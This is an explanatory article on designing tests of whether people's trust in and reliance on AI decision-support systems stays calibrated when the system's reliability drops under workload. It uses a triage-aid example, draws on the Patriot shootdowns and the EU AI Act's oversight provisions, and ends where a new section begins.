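# Testing whether people trust AI decision support appropriately when its reliability changes and they are under stress

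## Trust, reliance and reliability: the ideas the test depends on

An AI decision support system recommends an answer or action to a person, who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such systems to help read medical images, lenders use them to screen loan applications, and judges may consult them when setting bail. This works well only if the person can tell, at least some of the time, when a recommendation is worth following. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) began studying this problem decades ago with autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their work.

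For example, a clinician examines a scan for signs of a tumour, sees the AI's recommendation ("tumour" or "no tumour") and decides. The clinician will not learn which answer is correct until later, if ever.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Both conditions matter. A clinician who could check every recommendation against a biopsy in a second would not need to trust the system.

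In a rival definition from 1995, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still describes trust in those terms and keeps "reliance" for acting on advice. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because they use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not become behaviour. The clinician has read that the AI did well in a trial (belief), thinks well of it (attitude) and plans to follow its advice on unclear scans (intention). Whether the clinician then follows it (behaviour) can also depend on other things, such as a shortage of time or a strong conviction about one particular scan. Anyone who defines trust as the behaviour counts those other causes as trust.

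Reliance is the behaviour, which *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) defines as adhering to the AI's recommendations or overriding them. The paper stresses that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A clinician with forty scans to clear before noon may accept the answers of a system they think is mediocre, while a colleague who admires the system may overrule it because they are confident in their own reading. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) objects to research that treats a high acceptance rate for AI-written code as trust, and points out that many developers use tools whose accuracy they distrust. Reliance is also directly observable, unlike trust, as *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) notes.

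### Reliability and trustworthiness

Trust and reliance describe the person using the system, while reliability is how often the system's advice is correct in a stated set of cases. The set of cases matters because the same AI might be right on 90% of scans from a new machine and 70% of scans from an old one, so "80% reliable" means little until someone specifies the mix of scans.

Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. In *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) call a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario. They call it trustworthy without qualification only when it does so across all the conditions it was designed for. A clinician will require accuracy, but might also require privacy, or a warning when a scan is too blurred to judge.

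Lee and See group the reasons people trust automation into performance (what it does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability is part of performance. In a test that changes only reliability, a clinician whose trust rests mainly on understanding the system's method, or on faith in the hospital that bought it, may therefore keep trusting it through a run of errors that would reduce the trust of someone who judges it only by results.

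Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI, because an AI cannot betray anybody. Baltes and colleagues recount that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense. A test can mostly avoid this dispute, because its purpose is to check whether the clinician's expectations of the system fit its record, whatever those expectations are called.

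### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. The aim is calibrated trust, so increasing trust is an improvement only for someone who has too little.

It is hard to judge whether trust matches reliability because the two are measured in different units. A trust rating of five out of seven does not correspond to any particular percentage of correct scans. The comparison is clearest when the clinician estimates how many of the next hundred recommendations will be right, though this measures only the part of trust that concerns performance.

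An overall match between trust and capability can hide mismatches in particular situations, so Lee and See add two further aspects. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of scans with old scarring, in equal numbers, so that it averages 80%. A clinician who expects 82% on the clear scans and 78% on the scarred ones has the average right but very poor resolution, because their expectations differ by only four points when the AI's accuracy differs by thirty.

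*Specificity* is how finely a person varies their trust across a system's functions and over time. With high functional specificity, a clinician trusts the AI's tumour detection and its size measurements to different degrees, according to how good each function is. With low functional specificity, the clinician has a single level of trust for the whole product. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do, whereas trust with low temporal specificity reflects only the long-run record.

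Of these ideas, temporal specificity is the most relevant to a test in which reliability changes partway through. A clinician whose trust is accurate over the long run but has low temporal specificity would keep following the AI through a week when it performed badly. Lee and See use the term to cover both reacting to failures and the adjustment a person should make when the situation changes in a way that affects the system. For example, a clinician who notices that today's scans come from an unfamiliar machine might lower their expectations before seeing any mistakes. Walker and colleagues add that trust may be well calibrated for some situations and poorly calibrated for others, particularly those new to the person.

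Baltes and colleagues summarise another distinction philosophers make, between well-grounded trust, which fits the facts, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A person can have either without the other. A clinician who correctly guesses that the AI is right four times in five has well-grounded but unjustified trust. While conditions stay the same, that clinician looks identical to one who has studied the system's record. The two would probably differ once reliability changed, because the clinician who guessed would have no basis for updating that guess.

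### Misuse, disuse and the wrong cases

The standard terms for the behaviour that goes with miscalibrated trust come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined *misuse* as overreliance on automation and *disuse* as its neglect or underuse. They also named *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people involved. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

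*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts relying on an aid as misuse when ignoring it would have served the person better, and ignoring it as disuse when relying on it would have. Appropriate reliance therefore depends on the person's own accuracy as well as the system's reliability. If a trainee who reads 65% of scans correctly disagrees with an AI that is right on 80%, going with the AI is usually the better choice. For a specialist who reads 95% correctly, it usually isn't, unless the scan is of a kind the specialist finds hard.

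Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is the better bet and rejecting it when it is not. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, in which people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The two definitions can differ on a single scan, because advice that was the better bet can still turn out to be wrong. Over many scans they usually agree, because someone who judges well when to follow advice will accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice.

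A person with an accurate view of the AI can still make mistakes in relying on it. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 scans, and a clinician who knows this follows 80 recommendations and overrides 20. If each scan has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right one, so the clinician's accuracy depends on which 20 they override.

| Recommendations overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct final decisions |
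|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 wrong, 10 right | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 20 at random (on average 4 wrong, 16 right) | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| 20 right ones | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Schoeffer and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a person follows 70% of the advice of a 70%-accurate AI and gets anywhere from 40% to 100% of decisions right. In the random row, a clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad overrides a fifth of it because a fifth of it is wrong. That clinician gets 68 scans right, whereas accepting all the advice would have given 80. To do at least as well as accepting everything, the clinician would need at least half of the overrides to fall on advice that is wrong.

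The example also shows that "over-reliance" is ambiguous. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to people who follow the AI more often than it is right, and by that standard every clinician in the table relies on the AI to exactly the right degree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) classifies each case separately, so accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. By that standard, the clinician in the bottom row over-relies twenty times and under-relies twenty times. A figure for over-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses, and "accepted wrong advice" is the safer label for the case-by-case count.

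### Three things called calibration

So far, "calibration" has meant the calibration of a person's trust in a system. Papers on AI-assisted decisions also use the word for two other kinds of match, often without noting the difference.

Calibration can describe a person's confidence in themselves or the confidence score that many AI models attach to their answers. Either is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, if a clinician feels 90% sure about a group of scans, or a model displays 90% for them, about 90% of those answers should be right.

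Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, treat the person's confidence, the AI's confidence on the item at hand and the AI's overall accuracy as separate influences on reliance. They are right to separate them, because the AI's displayed confidence, the person's trust in the AI and the person's self-confidence can each be miscalibrated while the others are accurate. Suppose a model displays 99% confidence on every scan but is right on 80% of them. Its confidence is badly calibrated, but a clinician who has learned to ignore the display and expect four correct answers in five has well-calibrated trust. Another clinician may judge the AI's accuracy perfectly but overrate their own, and so reject good advice. Even well-calibrated scores can be unhelpful. A model that displays 80% on every scan and is right on 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help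 the clinician find the scans it got wrong.

### The two-step protocol

If the clinician sees the scan and the AI's recommendation together, and both the clinician and the AI answer "tumour", we can't tell from that scan alone whether the advice influenced the clinician, who may have reached the same answer without it. Tejeda and colleagues identify this ambiguity as a basic drawback of the *concurrent* design, which shows advice alongside the problem.

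The two-step protocol, also called the *sequential* design, removes much of the ambiguity by asking for an answer twice. The clinician reads the scan alone and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's recommendation and gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. Testers often collect more than the two answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants also rated their confidence on a seven-point scale each time they answered. Most current work uses this protocol, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that they reviewed.

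When the clinician's recorded first answer on a scan matches the AI's, the final answer reveals little about reliance, whether they are both right or both wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the clinician has to switch to the AI's answer or keep their own. Most of the information about reliance therefore comes from disagreements, and the measures that Schemmer and colleagues propose, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, use only those cases.

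Disagreements can be rare, however. If the clinician alone is right on 75% of scans and the AI on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 35 scans in 100, with the AI right on about 20 of those and the clinician on about 15. If they tend to get the same difficult scans wrong, as seems likely, they will disagree on fewer.

Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues chose to study the concurrent design because many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the advice arrives, and because people may anchor on the answer they have already given. A clinician who has committed to "no tumour" may defend it harder than one who had only begun to form a view. A clinician who switches might also have done so after a second look at the scan, even without the advice.

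Tejeda and colleagues developed a way to study reliance without asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants classify some images with the AI's help and some without, and a statistical model uses the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty. The model then estimates what the person would probably have answered alone, and how readily they switch to the AI's answer when the two conflict. These estimates are only as good as the model's assumptions, whereas the two-step protocol records switches directly. The two-step protocol is more artificial, but its direct record probably makes it the better choice for most tests of reliance. If clinicians will see the advice beside the scan in daily use, however, at least part of the test should present it that way too.

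## Stating calibrated trust as a requirement that can be failed

Many organisations that build or buy AI treat their users' trust as a goal in itself. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test military systems, traces this view through American defence policy. The Department of Defense's 2022 strategy for responsible AI names trust from soldiers, commanders and the public as its desired end state.

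There is a sensible argument for this, because a reliable system does no good if people refuse to use it, and trust seems to predict use. In several of the six studies reviewed in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), trust predicted whether people adopted an AI system or kept using it.

But adoption is only worthwhile if the system is good enough. Suppose a nurse in an emergency department sorts arriving patients into "see now" and "can wait", and an AI triage aid recommends one or the other. The nurse alone gets 80 patients in 100 right. If the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, and the nurse can't tell the aid's good advice from its bad, then more trust means following the aid in a larger share of disagreements.

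| Disagreements in which the nurse gives way | Correct decisions per 100 patients, aid right on 90% | Correct decisions per 100 patients, aid right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.5 | 75 |
| 75% | 87.5 | 65 |

A campaign to build trust that moves the nurse from 25% to 75% leads to five more correct decisions per 100 patients when the aid is good, and ten fewer when it is bad. The campaign does net harm if the aid is bad for more than a third of the patients it handles.

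A vendor could also meet a trust target by making the aid look transparent, without improving it. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that the mere appearance of transparency raises people's trust, unless they have a strong motive to examine what the system shows them. Razin and Alexander also point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust. Reliance built this way may be slow to fall. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that Fike and colleagues reviewed, participants' reliance on the AI fell by less than their trust ratings did after they saw it make errors.

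Razin and Alexander also blame excess trust for crashes involving Tesla cars. In early 2022 Tesla was the company the public most trusted to develop safe self-driving vehicles, and its cars accounted for 91% of crashes linked to self-driving features. They may be right that Tesla's popularity doesn't fully explain the figure, but a share of crashes depends on how many such cars are on the road and how much people use the feature, so it is weak evidence about trust, and their military example is more informative.

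### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-autonomous mode and an autonomous mode. According to Razin and Alexander, the Army knew the autonomous mode had problems when used against aircraft but judged it suitable for missile defence with people overseeing it.

The Army reported that its Patriot system succeeded against most of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged in the 1991 Gulf War. But the system failed to engage a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and it had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army and its main contractor praised the system despite these failures and an unpublished report that predicted further trouble.

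Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army tested the Patriot with a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, and many of these sorties had features that the tests had not included.

The Patriot intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and the means to examine the tracks, conclude that they weren't missiles, and either halt the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight. They did neither, because their training taught them to trust the system instead of questioning its unusual outputs.

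Razin and Alexander say that excess trust was one of many contributing factors, and that the deaths would have been prevented if any one of them had been absent. They also cite the known weakness of the autonomous mode, the thin testing against aircraft, the earlier warnings, and the confidence gained from past successes. If every factor was necessary, the case can't show how much trust mattered compared with the others, but it does show that human oversight failed to do its job.

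The Patriot's nine successful intercepts were against missiles, so they gave little evidence of how it would treat a friendly jet. Its errors were also so rare, with two shootdowns against tens of thousands of sorties, that an average across all friendly flights would have looked excellent. A useful requirement therefore has to specify the cases in which the system goes wrong. It also can't be a minimum level of trust, since crews with this training would presumably have scored well on a trust questionnaire.

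The Patriot differs from decision support in that its crews had to step in to stop an engagement, whereas a triage aid's advice has no effect until the nurse decides. Rejecting bad advice may be easier than stopping an engagement, because the nurse has to decide about every patient anyway.

### Writing the requirement

"Users should trust the aid appropriately" is a fine aim, but nobody could fail it, because it doesn't say what would count as failure. Here is a version for the triage aid that nurses could fail:

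> Triage nurses with at least a year's experience and the hospital's standard training on the aid sort adult patients into "see now" and "can wait". They work at the pace of the department's busiest shifts, one patient every five minutes, and learn a doctor's assessment of each patient about an hour later. The aid is at first right about 90% of patients in every age group. Then, without warning, its accuracy on patients over 75 falls to 60%, because it starts recommending "can wait" for people who need a doctor at once. Before the change, and from four hours after it, the nurses must accept no more than 30% of the aid's wrong recommendations and reject no more than 15% of its right ones. After the change, they must also meet both limits for patients over 75 taken separately.

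The figures only illustrate the form of the requirement, and choosing defensible ones is a separate job. The requirement specifies the users, the task, the reliability and stress conditions, how much wrong advice users may accept, how much right advice they may reject, and how long they have to adjust.

The users belong in it because a trainee and a senior nurse should not give way equally often.

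The reliability condition specifies where the aid gets worse as well as by how much. If a third of patients are over 75 and the aid's accuracy falls by 30 points for them alone, its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 80%. The limits apply to the older patients separately because otherwise good decisions about younger patients could make up for bad decisions about older ones.

The stress condition is there because a nurse who uses the aid well on a quiet afternoon may not do so when the waiting room is full. Razin and Alexander describe experiments in which people followed a robot guide during a simulated emergency after watching it make mistakes that would have caused serious injury or death.

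The requirement has two limits because either one alone is easy to meet. In the table below, the nurse working alone is again right on 80% of patients, and the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. "Accepted" means that the nurse's final decision matches the recommendation.

| How the nurse uses the aid | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | Fails |
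| Ignores it | 20% | 20% | Fails |
| Gives way in half of disagreements, at random | 60% | 10% | Fails |
| Gives way in 10% of disagreements when the aid is wrong and 50% when it is right | 28% | 10% | Passes |

With these limits, a nurse of this ability can pass only by telling good advice from bad at least some of the time. The row for ignoring the aid shows that this nurse makes the same mistake as the aid on 20% of its wrong recommendations, without any influence from it. The nurse could therefore meet a limit below 20% only if the recommendation prompted them to look again and correct the mistake.

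The time allowed for adjustment depends on what the nurses can find out. If they never learned how their patients turned out, they could notice the change only through recommendations that looked odd to them, and four hours might be far too short. But a longer allowance leaves more patients outside the limits. At one patient every five minutes, 48 patients arrive in four hours. About 16 of them are over 75, and the aid gives wrong advice on about six of those. The limits don't cover those six, so whoever sets the allowance is deciding how many such patients to accept before the nurses must have adapted.

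### Objections

Calibrated trust depends on who uses the triage aid. The same aid could pass with experienced nurses and fail with temporary staff who started that week. Razin and Alexander similarly argue that nobody can test trust or trustworthiness separately from the users. A pass should therefore certify the aid and its users together, which is why the statement names the nurses and their training. The pass lapses when the hospital hires different staff or the vendor updates the aid, and someone then has to repeat the test.

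The requirement limits what nurses do with advice, which answers another objection, that nobody can certify an attitude such as trust. Strictly speaking, this makes it a requirement for appropriate reliance, and a nurse with quite mistaken beliefs about the aid could still pass it. That seems acceptable for a safety requirement, since a nurse's opinion of the software can harm a patient only by affecting a decision. Attitudes are still worth measuring because they can help explain why nurses failed. A nurse who thought the aid was still excellent needs different help from one who had noticed its decline but was too rushed to act on it.

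Distrust may also be valuable in itself. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' future illnesses, then raises their premiums or refuses them cover. Although independent agencies have certified the system, a customer might still be right to distrust it because the insurer would profit from overestimating risk, even if it never does so, because the customer can't see how the scoring works, or because no machine should make such decisions. This distrust concerns how an organisation uses the system, so better engineering alone can't remove it.

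Paaßen and colleagues add the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take through their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. A hospital takes a risk when it installs a triage aid, but for the patient in the waiting room, who did not make that decision, the aid is a danger. On Luhmann's view, it makes no sense to ask that patient for trust. Paaßen and colleagues also cite experiments by Schul and colleagues in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies work less well. A sudden drop in an aid's reliability is plausibly such a situation. But other research they cite finds that distrust pushes people towards disbelieving correct information.

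They concede that their proposal, healthy distrust, overlaps with existing concepts and could leave useful systems under-used. They also accept that it takes knowledge or experience many people lack, and that it is little help to a worker whose employer insists on following the system. They still think the delay is worth it, given the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft involving AI.

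Much of this is compatible with the triage requirement, which sets no minimum level of trust. A wary nurse who double-checks every recommendation and still takes the good ones will pass. The insurer example is harder to reconcile with the requirement. Suppose a nurse refuses to use an accurate aid because the hospital bought it as an excuse to cut staff. That nurse would probably reject too much correct advice and fail, however good the reason. Before running the test, the hospital therefore has to decide whether it should be using the aid, because a pass doesn't answer that question. A pass also doesn't oblige patients to trust the aid.

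Benk and Sokol (2026) attack trust calibration more directly in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was perfectly calibrated, but we can infer almost nothing from that about whether the decision was good. Waiting for the fog to lift, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might all have been better.

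Their argument rests on a distinction in decision theory between small worlds, where people can list the possible states, options and consequences, and large worlds, where they can't. They argue that calibration requires three conditions that only small worlds reliably meet. First, there must be a known right answer against which to judge the advice. Second, the benchmark must stay the same, whereas an AI may change what its user wants. Third, the framing of the problem must be fixed, so that the only open question is whether to trust the recommendation. In large worlds, most of the difficulty lies in working out the goals and options, which a measure of reliance doesn't capture. They also say that researchers who study such decisions often reduce them to small-world versions that suit the method.

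Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs more than better mathematics. They say the framework of Guo and colleagues, which grounds reliance in statistical decision theory, works only once someone has settled the decision problem. They also concede that judging a decision by its process is hard, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

This is a good argument about scope. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant. Sorting patients by urgency is fairly close to a well-defined problem, because a panel of doctors can later say who needed immediate care. But the two-answer version is the kind of simplification they warn about, because a real nurse can also reassess someone who is waiting or ask a doctor to take a quick look. A pass would show that nurses handle the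 aid's recommendations well, but not whether the aid addresses the right problem.

Testers shouldn't write this kind of requirement for decisions that have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an AI that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider counts the results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The AI picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That is unfair by the provider's standard, but the person overseeing the system may reasonably judge it fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a third standard. Without an agreed answer, nobody can count how much wrong advice the overseer accepted.

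### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already addresses over-reliance. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and triage aids can count as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance include AI that prioritises patients in emergency departments without making a clinical assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text as amended up to July 2026), a high-risk system must reach its deployer, here the hospital, in a form that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The system must also enable them to understand its capacities and limitations, and to disregard or override its output.

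The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that summer. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), cites the late preparation of technical standards among the problems behind the changes. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A triage aid that makes clinical assessments might come under the later date if it counts as a medical device.

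Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure reliance. It sets no limit on how much wrong advice users may accept and prescribes no test with users. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, which a paragraph in the manual might satisfy. They argue instead that, because the article requires effective oversight, someone has to assess whether the steps taken to raise awareness worked. Their interpretation is persuasive, but the text doesn't state this requirement explicitly.

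Even on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a breach would be difficult to prove. One bad decision rarely shows automation bias, and recreating the circumstances in an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might for example check time stamps for signs that the overseer wasn't paying attention. Testing against a stated requirement before deployment would provide many decisions by the same kind of user on cases with known right answers, which a single case can't provide.

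They also point out that over-reliance is the only bias Article 14 names, so a provider may find it safest to design a system that encourages people to override it too often. The limit on how often nurses reject correct advice guards against that. Their other concern is that the Act makes the provider responsible for addressing automation bias, while the hospital controls workload and staffing, which also affect it. If nurses fail the test only at the busiest pace, the hospital may have as much to fix as the vendor.

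Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance checks to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might ask whether the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust" AI outputs. An auditor could tick that box for a nurse who then accepts every wrong recommendation. An experiment would have overseers work with the system for a set period and record whether they catch its errors. This would give much better evidence, but it requires people trained in behavioural research, the results may not apply in other settings, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

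A standard based on measurement could still arrive before the rules apply. European standards bodies are working on technical standards for the Act, and the amended law requires the Commission to write guidelines on several articles, including Article 14. But lawmakers have loosened a related duty on AI literacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Act used to require organisations to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations now have to support its development, and under the amended text they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

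## Deciding what to record: what people say and what they do

The triage requirement limits what nurses do with the aid's advice, so the test has to record their decisions. Other records can help explain why a nurse failed, but collecting them requires interruptions or extra equipment.

| Record | Example in the triage test | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | A dozen statements about the aid, each with a rating from 1 to 7 | After a block of work | Too slow to follow changes |
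| Single slider | "I trust this aid", from "not at all" to "completely" | Every few patients | Mixes expected accuracy with other feelings |
| Estimate of accuracy | "Of the next 20 recommendations, how many will be right?" | At breaks | Covers only expected performance |
| Agreement and switching | The nurse's answers before and after the advice | Every patient | Agreement alone includes patients on whom the nurse and the aid already agreed |
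| Response time and checking | Seconds to decide, and whether the nurse opened the patient's history | Every patient | Workload affects both |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating, gaze, brain activity | Continuously | Needs a model that may fail on new people |

### Questionnaires and sliders

The best-known trust questionnaire is the twelve-item scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, which includes statements about suspicion and wariness as well as reliability. The Trust of Automated Systems Test is shorter and covers how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. Both are too long to repeat every few minutes.

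A slider is quick enough to use repeatedly during a task. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The task paused every 45 seconds while participants rated the statement "I trust this autonomous system" from "Not at all" to "Completely". They also filled in the Jian questionnaire after each six-minute trial. The two measures matched fairly closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

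Repeated ratings can also show changes in trust that a single score misses. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) collected a rating every 30 seconds during a version of the same task. In one trial of about 11 minutes, one participant's ratings ranged over 76% of the scale, while another's stayed within 15% of it. A questionnaire at the end of the trial could have given both participants the same score.

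Asking people about trust might change how they behave. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested this with 149 people who judged patterns of geometric shapes with an AI's help. Participants answered a shorter or longer trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of decisions. Neither the timing nor the length affected their behaviour, measured by agreement with the AI and time on the task. This is reassuring about an occasional questionnaire, but less so about a slider that interrupts the work every 30 seconds. For nurses who see a patient every five minutes, a slider after every third or fourth patient seems a reasonable compromise.

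Ratings have biases too. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) mention people's wish to give socially acceptable answers and "initial elevation", the tendency for first answers to be higher than later ones. Initial elevation matters when reliability drops partway through a test, because ratings might have fallen a little even without the drop. A few practice ratings beforehand should help, as would a comparison group whose aid stays equally reliable throughout.

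### Comparing trust with accuracy

A trust rating can't be compared directly with an aid's accuracy, because nothing ties the points on the rating scale to percentages. Suppose a nurse rates their trust at 5 out of 7, and the aid is right on 70% of patients. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which suggests slightly too much trust. But the scale starts at 1, so a rating of 5 is four of the six steps from bottom to top, or 67%, which suggests too little. Neither conversion is better than the other. The step from 2 to 3 may not even mean the same change in trust as the step from 6 to 7.

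Qin and colleagues also told participants to base their slider ratings on both the system's performance and their feelings towards it. That is a sensible way to measure trust as an attitude, but someone with an accurate view of the system's error rate can still give it a low rating.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to give questionnaire scores a more general meaning. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payments. Participants filled in a nine-item questionnaire and chose one of seven answers to describe their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". In the payments survey, the questionnaire scores did not reliably separate several neighbouring answers, so the researchers merged the seven answers into four. They suggest that the highest answer may indicate overtrust and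 the lowest ones undertrust, but they couldn't check this because they didn't measure how well either system worked. They acknowledge that the score needs to be interpreted in context.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't solve the problem either. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust in a system they used matched its performance. People who trusted their system more also tended to think their trust was better calibrated. We would expect this from overconfident users as well as from well-informed ones. Rehman notes that the survey measured perceived calibration, and that measuring actual calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

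An estimate in percent avoids the conversion problem. The tester might ask a nurse, "Of the aid's next 20 recommendations for patients over 75, how many do you expect to be right?" If the nurse answers 17, or 85%, and the aid's accuracy for those patients is 60%, the nurse overestimates its accuracy by 25 percentage points. The tester should compare the estimate with the accuracy set for the test rather than with the next 20 results, because an aid that is right 60% of the time could easily get 10 or 14 right by chance.

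Asking only about patients over 75 would suggest to nurses that the aid has a problem with that group. Asking about several groups, such as patients who arrive by ambulance or with chest pain, weakens that hint. It also shows whether nurses' expectations follow the differences in the aid's accuracy between groups, which Lee and See call resolution. Nurses should also estimate their own accuracy, because whether to follow the aid depends on both their accuracy and the aid's.

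In a more demanding version, nurses estimate how likely each recommendation is to be right. The tester then gathers all the recommendations that a nurse rated at, say, 70% and checks whether about 70% of them were right. Meteorologists have long checked rain forecasts this way. This method gives much more detail than an occasional estimate, but it adds a question about every patient and may make nurses think harder about the advice than they normally would.

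### Agreement, switching and checking

Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the aid's advice. It is easy to record, but it can make the less reliant of two people look more reliant. Suppose nurse A's first answer matches the aid's on 90 patients in 100, and A switches to the aid's answer on one of the other ten. Nurse B's first answer matches on 60, and B switches on 20 of the other 40. Agreement is 91% for A and 80% for B, even though A switched in only a tenth of disagreements and B switched in half.

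Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found a similar contrast. In their online experiment, 298 people judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Participants' decisions matched the advice 73% of the time, but those who gave a first answer before seeing the advice switched in only 35% of the cases where the two differed.

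Spillner and colleagues also found that participants who answered first accepted more wrong advice than those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The researchers had expected the opposite because an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced acceptance of wrong advice. This conflict is another reason to include some patients for whom nurses see the advice immediately. The tester can't record switching for those patients but can still count how often nurses accept wrong advice.

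Software can also log what people do before they decide. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded how long participants spent reviewing the evidence, what share of the system's classifications they reviewed, and how often they left a classification unchanged without reviewing it. In triage, the software could log whether the nurse opened the patient's history before accepting "can wait", because accepting wrong advice after checking is a different problem from never checking.

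These logs don't interrupt anyone, but it is hard to infer trust from them. A quick acceptance might mean that the nurse trusts the aid, that the patient was an easy case or that six more people were waiting. Comparing decisions about similar patients made at the same pace of work removes some of the ambiguity.

### When attitude and behaviour come apart

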